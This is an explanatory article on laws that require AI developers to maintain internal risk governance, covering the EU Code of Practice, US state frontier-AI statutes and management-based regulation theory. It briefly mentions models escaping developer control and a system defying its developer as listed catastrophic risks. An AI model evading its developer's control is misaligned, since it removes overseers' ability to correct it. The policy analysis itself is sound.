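# Legal mandates for internal risk governance at AI developers

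## What a governance mandate is and which ones exist

A governance mandate is a legal requirement that a company maintain particular internal bodies, roles, processes or reporting lines for managing risk. Banks and listed companies have worked under such requirements for decades. Legislators in the European Union, China and several US states have written them for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the newest apply to the few firms that train the largest models, which are used in products such as ChatGPT.

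Two hypothetical rules show how a governance mandate differs from product regulation. A product rule might prohibit a developer from releasing a model that fails a test of whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. An organisational rule might require the developer to make a board committee responsible for that risk and to have someone who takes no part in product development monitor it. An inspector needs the model and the test to enforce the first rule, but needs the committee's minutes, an organisation chart and probably some interviews to enforce the second. Complying with either rule guarantees little about the other, so a company with an impeccable committee can still release a dangerous model.

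A legislator might regulate the developer's organisation rather than its models mostly because nobody can yet write down the right tests and expect them to last. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a jointly written report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that the companies hold much of the expertise, which is why California lets them design their own risk management and has public bodies verify it. Scholars call the general approach management-based regulation. Testing a model's behaviour also cannot prevent some dangers, such as a thief copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

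### Four jobs and three lines

Governance mandates keep returning to the same four jobs. The clearest list for AI comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to give developers one way of complying with the EU's AI Act. In slightly plainer words than the Code's:

- Oversight: someone above the executives watches whether the company's risk management works.
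- Ownership: the people whose decisions create the risk manage it, and manage the response when something goes wrong.
- Monitoring and challenge (the Code's phrase is "support and monitoring"): someone outside the business of building products helps the owners, checks on them and objects when necessary.
- Assurance: someone independent gathers evidence and reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate.

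Other laws use other words, and several ask for only one or two of these.

EU texts use the term "management body" for what an American would call the board and the top executives. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, gives that body an executive function, which is to set strategy and run the company from day to day, and a supervisory function, which is to oversee the executives' decisions. National law determines whether the same people may do both. Another recurring term, "internal controls", means the procedures and checks a company uses to make sure that people follow its own rules. Examples include requiring two people to approve any download of a model's weights and keeping a log of who asked.

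The three lines model is the usual way to arrange the four jobs. Suppose a developer with three hundred employees is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The head of research and her team leaders are the first line. They built the model, own the risk, and propose to release it with a filter that blocks requests for attack code. The chief risk officer, who has no product to ship, is the second line. He reruns the tests with more time and better prompts, finds that the filter misses one request in twenty, and objects until the researchers fix it. Some months later an internal auditor, the third line, reviews the files on the last six releases. She checks whether anyone answered the risk officer's objections each time or overrode them to meet a deadline, and she reports her findings to the board's risk committee without going through the chief executive.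 The committee provides oversight from outside the three lines and depends on them for nearly all its information.

The risk officer and the auditor both check other people's work, but the risk officer takes part in decisions while the company is making them, and the auditor later examines his work along with everyone else's. If she had helped design the filter tests, her opinion of them would be much less credible.

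In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define assurance as evidence-backed statements that a company's governance, risk management and controls are effective. Internal audit, the profession that supplies such statements from inside a company, goes back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed firms, finance and the public sector. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal audit could examine three things at an AI developer: the model (whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves), the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and the governance above it (who decides on a release, and who can override that decision).

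Their comparison is relevant to the choice between regulating the product and regulating the organisation. Assurance about a model is the most direct, but they expect it to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. Assurance about governance should last longer, since committees and reporting lines change less often. This ranking is their judgement, and they offer no measurements to support it. The difficulty with organisational rules also remains, because even a lasting finding that the release committee works properly is only indirect evidence that the model is safe.

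### The forms a mandate can take

Legislators can mandate these jobs in several ways, and their choice determines how much the company decides for itself.

The most direct kind of mandate prescribes a structure. The law names a committee or officer and specifies whom they report to. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires a compliance function (a unit independent of the business that monitors whether the company obeys the law). An inspector can verify a structure quickly, but for the same reason a company can set one up quickly without changing how it makes decisions, which critics call cosmetic compliance.

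A legislator can instead require a process or management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing, record-keeping and correcting faults, and leave the company more freedom over who runs them. The AI Act does this for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, whose providers will need a quality management system. Chinese rules require companies to have internal systems of security responsibility.

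US states have mostly chosen to make companies publish their own governance arrangements and then follow them. The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses, reduces and governs the gravest risks. The company therefore writes much of the rule that binds it, and the state mainly enforces whether the company does what the document says. This gives companies some incentive to promise less. So long as a framework covers the topics that the statute lists, a modest one that staff follow to the letter is harder to fault than an ambitious one that they sometimes fail to meet.

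A signing requirement applies to an individual officer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US corporate accounting law that followed the Enron scandal, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. The theory is that an officer who must sign a statement will first build whatever checks she needs.

A law can also require an outside audit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, likens the future auditors of AI developers to financial accounting firms that verify safety protocols and legal compliance. The comparison is useful up to a point, but an auditor needs a standard to audit against. An audit duty therefore has to be combined with one of the other forms of mandate, and it can be no more demanding than the standard that mandate sets.

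The most intrusive form of governance mandate puts a supervisor inside the company. Bank examiners, for example, have continuing access to a bank's books and staff, and much of what they learn stays confidential. They can demand changes before any harm has occurred, and unlike auditors, who give an opinion, they have the state's authority behind them when management disagrees.

### Whom the instruments cover

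The US state laws apply to frontier developers. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. The laws target catastrophic risk, which the three states define almost identically, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with weapons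 of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

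The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for harms that arise from a service, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to minors and elections. OpenAI now has to deal with both meanings. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* records that ChatGPT came under that Act's strictest tier in August 2026 as a very large online search engine.

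### What binds and what does not

A binding instrument is one that a public authority can enforce. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with a binding duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a developer may sign the Code or satisfy the AI Act by other means. A developer that refuses to sign is still bound by the duty, and the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

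The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in 2026, is only a pledge. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, counts it among the voluntary safeguards that the Trump administration has favoured, and reports that the mandatory bills in Congress have not become law. The best known of these bills is the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of its two sponsors is reworking it, possibly without the other. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full new text was still unreleased at the end of November.

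The state laws still stand. Federal efforts to override them have so far produced an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). More proposals are on the way. Australia announced in November that it would legislate, but released no draft law with the announcement, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). California published recommendations for further legislation the same month, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). A Utah legislator who withdrew a frontier AI bill this year intends to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

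The table includes Sarbanes-Oxley and bank supervision, which already bind companies in financial reporting and banking, because reformers want to borrow them for AI. The table leaves out Connecticut's law, which is narrower and, in Tam's summary, concentrates on internal channels for reporting risk and on whistleblower protection.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Status on 4 December 2026 | Companies covered | Form of mandate |
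|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU | Binding since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Process |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | EU | Voluntary route to showing compliance with the duties above | Providers that sign | Structure and process |
| AI Act, quality management system | EU | Binding law; duty not yet applicable | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Management system |
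| Digital Services Act | EU | Binding; ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Structure |
| SB 53 | California | Binding since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish and follow |
| RAISE Act | New York | Binding law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish and follow |
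| SB 315 | Illinois | Binding law; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish and follow; outside audit |
| Rules on algorithms and generative AI | China | Binding | Providers of online algorithmic and generative AI services | Process |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | United States | Binding, for financial reporting | Companies with publicly traded securities | Officer's signature; outside audit |
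| Bank supervision | United States | Binding, for banking | Banks | Supervisor inside |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | United States | Bare pledge | Companies that signed | Internal controls; outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Proposed; under revision | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure; outside audit |
| Australian AI Standards | Australia | Proposed; no draft law | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Publish and follow; outside evaluation |
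| Recommendations of 18 November 2026 | California | Proposed | AI developers, scope still open | Continuing oversight, form still open |

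## Regulating management instead of conduct

Much of the theory behind governance mandates comes from work on food, chemicals and pollution. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) examined when governments should require meat packers and chemical plants to write safety plans, rather than tell them which equipment to install or how clean the product must be. Under this approach, which they called management-based regulation, the firm must plan and manage its own risks, and the state prescribes neither a technology nor an outcome.

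### Planning, acting and output

A regulator can intervene at the planning, acting, or output stage of a firm's work. In a meat-processing plant, a rule for the acting stage might specify a type of chiller, and a rule for the output stage might cap the bacteria in the finished meat. A rule for the planning stage would require the plant to work out where contamination could enter, decide how to stop it, and keep records.

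Since the late 1990s, US meat and poultry plants have worked under a planning rule called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The plant draws a flow chart of production, lists what could go wrong at each step, and identifies the points, such as cooking, where it can remove or reduce the hazard. For each point it sets a limit (a minimum temperature, say), decides how often to check, and writes down what staff will do when a check fails. The plan doesn't need approval in advance, but inspectors can later find it inadequate.

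Coglianese and Lazer argue for regulating how firms plan when both prescribing the means and setting a target for the outcome are difficult for the regulator. Prescribing the means is easier when firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, because one good solution then suits them all. Setting a target is easier when officials can measure the outcome or something closely correlated with it. Meat processing met neither condition. Inspectors had traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results could arrive after perishable meat had left the plant. The plants also differed too much for one set of instructions. In such cases, a planning rule draws on what the firm knows about its own equipment and staff.

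### The conditions applied to frontier AI

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition about differences between firms. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and those models are broadly similar. However, Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as homogeneous only if its technology is also stable over time, and frontier AI is far from homogeneous by that standard because its technology changes so quickly. For example, a rule written in 2023 to require filters on a chatbot's answers would have done little about software agents that work unattended for hours.

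The outcome is also hard to measure, for a slightly different reason than in food. Regulators can count the victims of a catastrophe only after the rule has failed to prevent it. They therefore need a proxy, and the obvious candidate is a test for dangerous capabilities, but how well such tests predict real harm is still in dispute. If the tests became cheap and reliable, legislators could set a pass mark, and much of the case for regulating management would disappear.

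Coglianese and Lazer also assume, for the sake of analysis, that a firm can find out how to achieve the public goal more easily than the government can. This assumption is weaker for AI. A meat plant's managers may not know which of their machines is contaminated, but microbiologists know what Salmonella is and what temperature kills it. A frontier developer knows more about its model than any official does, but it may have no good way of telling which test score corresponds to a real ability to help with an attack. A planning duty can make the developer look for a way to tell, but it may not find one until the science improves.

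The small number of AI developers helps the regulator. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the federal rule on chemical process safety covered more than 25,000 facilities, too many for officials to approve each plan in advance. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had fewer resources, checked plans afterwards. An agency overseeing fifteen developers could read every plan closely if it employed people who understood them.

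Regulators can also choose different instruments for different parts of the problem. A rule requiring two people to approve any download of model weights prescribes a means, and it would probably suit every developer. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a US National Academies study, observes that regulators often combine the two kinds of rule.

### When a firm will plan in earnest

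A firm that knows more than its regulator may still have no reason to act on what it knows. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost of C, and then whether to carry out the plan. By planning, the firm learns M, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Beforehand it knows only the expected value, E(M). The expected penalty is P₁ for failing to plan and P₂ for planning but not following through.

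A firm that has a plan will carry it out if M, its net gain from doing so, is greater than −P₂, where P₂ is the penalty for not following through. This means a firm will carry out even a plan that loses it money, as long as the loss is smaller than the penalty. It will make a plan if E(M) − C is greater than −P₁, where E(M) is the net gain it expects from carrying out the plan, C is the cost of making the plan, and P₁ is the penalty for not making one. Setting both penalties to zero shows what the firm would do without the law, and so what the law has to enforce.

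| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan then pay? | What the law must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law requires factories to analyse their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, but does not require them to follow the plan. It rests on the theory that planning alone is enough. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of the facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The officials running the scheme had asked facilities to look for reductions that made economic sense, and many apparently found them.

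Enforcing the implementation of plans, but not the planning itself, can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that the regulator will require, which costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm has a financial reason not to plan.

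A frontier developer can face the same choice. A thorough search for dangerous capabilities might force it to delay a profitable release, while a cursory one probably would not. Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row of the table is probably the most common case, and catastrophic risk seems to belong there because most of the victims would be outside the company. A legislator would then need penalties at both stages and officials who could judge how well the developer searched and how well it followed through.

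Deciding how precisely to define a good plan is harder. Massachusetts asked for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives, which gives an inspector little to enforce. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on chemical accidents listed what the operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to emergency shutdown, and required refresher training at least every three years. Greater detail makes evasion harder, but it takes away the flexibility that justified regulating management. Some agencies keep the binding rule general and put the detail into guidance, but firms may still treat the guidance as binding and lose the flexibility anyway.

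### Meta-regulation

Scholars of meta-regulation, in which the state regulates how firms regulate themselves, emphasise what the state does after a firm has written its plan. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe a government that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed an early version in 1982 called enforced self-regulation. Each company would write its own rules, a public agency would approve them, and the company's compliance staff would do most of the monitoring. If managers overruled the head of compliance, she would have to tell the agency. In the earlier example of a model with a leaky filter, the risk officer who was overruled on the release would have a legal duty to report the decision.

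Braithwaite and the economist Ian Ayres added a theory of sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They described a pyramid with persuasion at the bottom, then warnings and fines, then prosecution, and the loss of the firm's licence at the top. An official should start at the bottom and move up only if the firm does not cooperate. They argued that persuasion works better when both parties know that the severe sanctions exist. That condition is hard to meet with AI developers, because a regulator can revoke a licence only where the law requires one, and a fine that is small beside the revenue from a new model may not deter a developer.

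Christine Parker, a legal scholar who studied corporate compliance staff, made the fullest case for this approach in *The Open Corporation* (2002). She argued that self-regulation works when a company opens its decisions to outside values and outside people, and when its compliance staff have enough standing to influence the business. She also argued that the company should evaluate its own system, and that the regulator should examine that evaluation and learn from it. A developer with a technically excellent risk team that never hears from anyone outside the company could satisfy HACCP-style planning requirements but would fall short of Parker's standard.

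### Leashes and guardrails

The most direct application of these ideas to AI is *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum (2025), a legal scholar and a computer scientist. They argue that guardrails, which are fixed barriers along a known road, don't suit AI because it has too many uses for a regulator to put barriers around each one. A leash lets the dog explore but requires somebody to hold the other end. Their example of a guardrail that fails is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban might even stop developers from detecting the problem.

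Under Coglianese and Crum's approach, a developer would document what a system is for, search thoroughly for possible failures and harms, act on what it found, and keep checking after release. The law could require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. It could also give regulators access to the records and provide for outside auditors. Coglianese and Crum apply this to the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but they already knew how the accident happened, and a reviewer at the time would not have.

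They accept that some fixed rules are useful, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline when a user asks for self-harm instructions. They would also tighten oversight of a system with a bad record, up to requiring the regulator to approve the management plan.

Coglianese and Crum base much of their case on the variety of AI, from cancer screening to film recommendations. That variety matters less for a law that covers only a handful of frontier developers, so the argument for such a law has to depend more on how fast AI changes. Their leash metaphor also assumes a handler who wants to restrain the dog. Coglianese and Crum distinguish between a firm with bad aims, a firm with good aims that has trained its system badly, and a system that defies its developer. Management duties suit the badly trained system best. If the firm's own aims are the problem, its plan will reflect those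 aims, and a legislator has to rely on outside checks and penalties.

### Evidence from pollution and food

Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that few empirical studies of these rules existed. The best-designed study discussed here is Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007). Fourteen US states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and others did not, so Bennear could compare changes at plants under the rules with changes at plants elsewhere, using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The plants under the rules cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

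The comparison group makes this evidence much stronger than a simple fall in pollution would be. Massachusetts credited its law with part of an 87% reduction in toxic emissions over the 1990s, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that many nearby states without comparable laws also did better than the national average.

One weakness is that the release figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory. Bennear examined whether plants under the rules had begun to report fewer chemicals, which might have made them look cleaner than they were. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution-prevention plans, explains that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether officials can verify them.

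The figures for food are encouraging but harder to interpret. After HACCP began, the US Department of Agriculture found Salmonella about 10 to 60% less often in the meat it sampled, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that federal health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report both figures, warn that these before-and-after comparisons do not control for other causes. Coglianese and Crum also cite research on the equivalent rule for fruit juice (Minor and Parrett, 2017) as showing a decrease in foodborne illness.

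Compliance with the meat rule was poor. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not completed their hazard analysis. Contamination fell even though much of the planning was defective. Incomplete plans may still have been useful, or the improvement may have come from the limits for Salmonella and E. coli that the department added in the same package and enforced by testing the meat. The before-and-after figures cannot separate the effects of the plans and the tests.

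The pollution study and the food data measure frequent harms, so they cannot show that planning prevents catastrophes, which are rare. Chemical accidents are a closer parallel to the risks of frontier AI. The United States introduced planning rules for them after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But the first of the federal rules dates from 1992, so it could not have directly affected claims in the first five years of that period.

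A decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a mandate had worked, even if it had halved the risk. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a mandate halves that chance. The probability of ten years with no catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, without the mandate and 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, with it. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), an article about the National Academies study, makes the general point that effects on rare and complex failures are particularly hard to demonstrate. The study's committee still thought management rules valuable for such risks, depending on how the rules are designed and how capable the regulator and the firm are.

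For frontier AI, researchers will probably have to settle for intermediate evidence, such as whether a risk team's objections delay releases or whether developers find more faults before launch. This evidence is worth collecting, but it shows only that management has improved, and researchers would still have to infer the effect on catastrophes.

### Cosmetic compliance, delegated law and the 2008 crisis

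Kimberly Krawiec, a US law professor, named the best-known objection in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an internal compliance programme. Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that these programmes deter misconduct, and that they may exist largely for show. Courts and regulators can check whether a company has a code of conduct or a training course much more easily than whether it affects anyone's behaviour. The law may then deter too little misconduct while companies spend heavily on paperwork.

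Coglianese and Lazer concede much of this. A firm that expects to lose money by carrying out a plan has every reason to write one that costs little to carry out. It may also leave out hazards that an inspector would be unlikely to notice, which are the ones the state wanted the firm's expertise to reveal. Coglianese and Crum expect some firms to comply only superficially unless somebody audits them. Bennear's result is the best reply, because it suggests that at least one family of planning rules changed what factories did. It would be less reassuring to a critic who thinks the factories mostly found ways to save money. Krawiec's objection is strongest where a compliance programme earns the company leniency, so a legislator can weaken it by giving credit for a structure only when there is evidence that it works.

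In *Regulation as Delegation* (2006), Kenneth Bamberger, another legal scholar, argued that a government that sets a broad goal and leaves the details to firms has delegated part of its lawmaking to them, much as a legislature delegates to an agency. An agency usually has to explain its rules in public and defend them in court, but a firm does not, and its routines may screen out information about risks that do not fit the business. For example, if the law requires a developer to reduce a risk to an acceptable level and a product manager decides that the developer's filter may miss one dangerous request in fifty, the manager has settled a question of public safety that the legislature left open.

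Someone has to fill in the details of a legal mandate, and officials who know less than the firm may do it badly. The better response to Bamberger is to make the firm's interpretation visible and open to challenge. A duty to publish the frontier AI framework partly achieves this if the framework contains the actual thresholds and a public body can reject them. Without that power, the developer would still control the interpretation.

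Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, examined a much larger failure in *Paradoxes and Failures* (2012), the regulation of banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere had relied heavily on broad principles and on banks' own risk management. International rules let large banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital they needed. Many banks had risk committees and elaborate models, but these did not prevent the crisis. Black concluded that these regulatory methods depend on conditions that regulators had taken for granted, including firms whose controls serve public as well as private aims, and supervisors able and willing to challenge those firms.

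Supporters of meta-regulation can reply that the state had neglected its own role, since Braithwaite and Parker never proposed that it should simply trust the firm. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the same neglect could easily recur wherever an industry is profitable, technically difficult and popular with governments.

Having inspectors on site does not solve the problem either. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they had trained for visual inspection and could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Two of the department's largest offices estimated they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The FDA's inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. On about half of those visits the line was not running, so they could check only the paperwork.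 An AI agency might have far fewer firms to visit, but each new model could make a firm's existing plan obsolete.

### Conditions for a mandate that works

Auditing and field inspections can help a regulator enforce management rules, as the National Academies committee noted, but it also has to consider how to help firms comply. Together with Coglianese and Lazer's analysis and the objections above, this suggests that a governance mandate for AI developers is most likely to work when:

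- Officials can neither prescribe a safe method nor measure the danger cheaply, and they add specific rules for any part of the problem where they can.
- The developer has the knowledge to find its own risks, or the mandate makes it pay for the research.
- Penalties apply both to a careless search for risks and to a failure to act on the results, and they exceed what the developer would save.
- People with technical skill, who do not depend on the developer's goodwill, judge whether the analysis is sound as well as whether it exists.
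- Those people can see the underlying records, and the law protects employees who report false ones.
- The regulator has stronger sanctions in reserve and is willing to use them against a company that the government would like to see succeed.

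## Who answers for systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice sets out in some detail how a developer's board, executives and auditors should divide responsibility for systemic risk. But the Code is voluntary, and the binding law behind it contains almost nothing about how a company should organise itself.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk four duties:

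- Evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

None of these duties mentions a board, a risk officer or an auditor. The closest text is in Recital 114, which gives examples of how a provider might keep assessing and mitigating risk, including a risk-management policy with "accountability and governance processes". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties of their own. The Code cites both provisions as the legal basis for its rules on responsibility. The AI Office could reasonably argue that a company cannot keep mitigating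 a risk that nobody there is responsible for. That argument supports having somebody in charge, but it doesn't support requiring a board committee or a separate risk officer.

Article 55(2) of the Act allows a provider to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this could involve gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation, and signatories are likely to face fewer audits.

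The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, but not for breaking a commitment in the Code. If a signatory ignored the Code's rules on responsibility, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act, most likely of the duty to assess and mitigate risk. A developer with unclear reporting lines but excellent risk assessments may not have infringed the Act.

### Commitment 8

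The rules on responsibility are in Commitment 8 of the European Commission's Code. Its Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define who is responsible for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and to allocate these jobs across five levels of the company:

- the board (the management body in its supervisory function) or another suitable independent body
- the top executives
- the operational teams
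- internal assurance providers, such as an audit department
- external assurance providers, such as outside auditors

The measure lists the two kinds of assurance provider only "if available". A signatory must therefore make someone responsible for assurance, but this part of the measure does not require it to set up an audit department.

The Code presumes that a company fulfils Measure 8.1 if it meets all the conditions in the table below. A company may organise itself differently, but it would then have to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement works.

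| Job | Condition for the presumption | Relief for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One board member may have primary responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the research or product work that may create the risk, with operational managers under them | None |
| Monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research, product development or similar work | At least one executive with the task; the text does not repeat the ban on a business role |
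| Assurance | A suitable party, such as a head of internal audit, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the arrangements |

This applies the three lines model to specific job titles, but it only partly separates the risk owner from the monitor. The chief risk officer may still report to a chief executive who is also responsible for research and sales. The monitoring condition does not give the risk officer the power to stop a release or the right to take an objection to the board.

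The relief for smaller companies depends on size, which is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. EU law generally classes a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The Code extends the relief to "small mid-caps", which can be somewhat larger. A well-funded laboratory with 150 researchers and no product yet could train a model far above the AI Act's compute threshold and still qualify, if no larger company owns a big stake in it.

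Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum for any of them. A bank's risk department would not expect to see computing power on that list. At an AI developer, a monitoring team that wants to rerun a week of tests needs the same chips that the product teams want for training, and it will probably have to wait unless a share is reserved for it.

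Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and lists seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Those who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff know the framework and feel comfortable raising concerns.
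- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

An inspector could verify the annual notice in minutes. The reporting channels are harder to judge, because a lack of reports may mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to report. The indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company that does badly on one can cite the others.

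### How far the qualifying words go

A signatory must allocate the four jobs "as suitable" for its governance structure and organisational complexity. The conditions in the table apply "as appropriate" for the systemic risks of its models. "As suitable" gives a company more latitude, because the company chooses its own structure. A founder who makes every important decision could describe almost any arrangement as suitable for the company. "As appropriate" depends on the model's risks, so a more dangerous model should make a weak arrangement harder to defend.

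The Code's glossary also limits how loosely a company can interpret "appropriate". The word means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and the definition does not mention convenience or cost. The recitals add that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. This is easier to apply to security techniques than to organisational structure, since there is no agreed state of the art for the independence of a chief risk officer. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as best, so the companies collectively set their own standard.

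The Code does give the AI Office written records to check. A signatory must describe in its safety and security framework how it allocates responsibility, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It must also keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must assess whether it has followed the framework, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. An official with these documents could compare the people given responsibility in the framework with the people who approved the last release.

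### A head of research who also runs monitoring

Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees has signed the Code. Its board has a risk committee, and the head of internal audit reports to that committee. The head of research, a top executive, is responsible for the risk from the company's models, and the safety monitoring team also reports to her. The team finds that a new model gives novices more help with dangerous laboratory work than expected. The head of research decides both whether the finding is sound and whether the release stays on schedule.

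The company meets the conditions for oversight, ownership and assurance but fails the one for monitoring, because the executive in charge of monitoring also runs research. The presumption requires every condition, so the company loses it for all of Measure 8.1, though the company may still comply with the measure.

The company's most promising argument is that the presumption describes only one way to comply. The company has defined all four jobs and allocated them across its levels, and the basic duty does not forbid one person from holding two of them. It could strengthen the case with other safeguards, such as having the monitoring team send its findings to the board's risk committee and the head of research at the same time, or having outside testers repeat the most important tests before each release. The Code's recitals give some support to alternative methods that achieve equal or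 better safety more efficiently.

The company could also argue that separating the roles is not "appropriate" for its risks, but this argument would be weaker because the monitoring condition contains the words "must not" and the company is large. As a last resort, the company could abandon the Code and point out that Article 55 does not mention monitoring executives. It would then have to show by other means that its risk assessments are good, which is difficult when the person who wants to release the model also approves the assessments.

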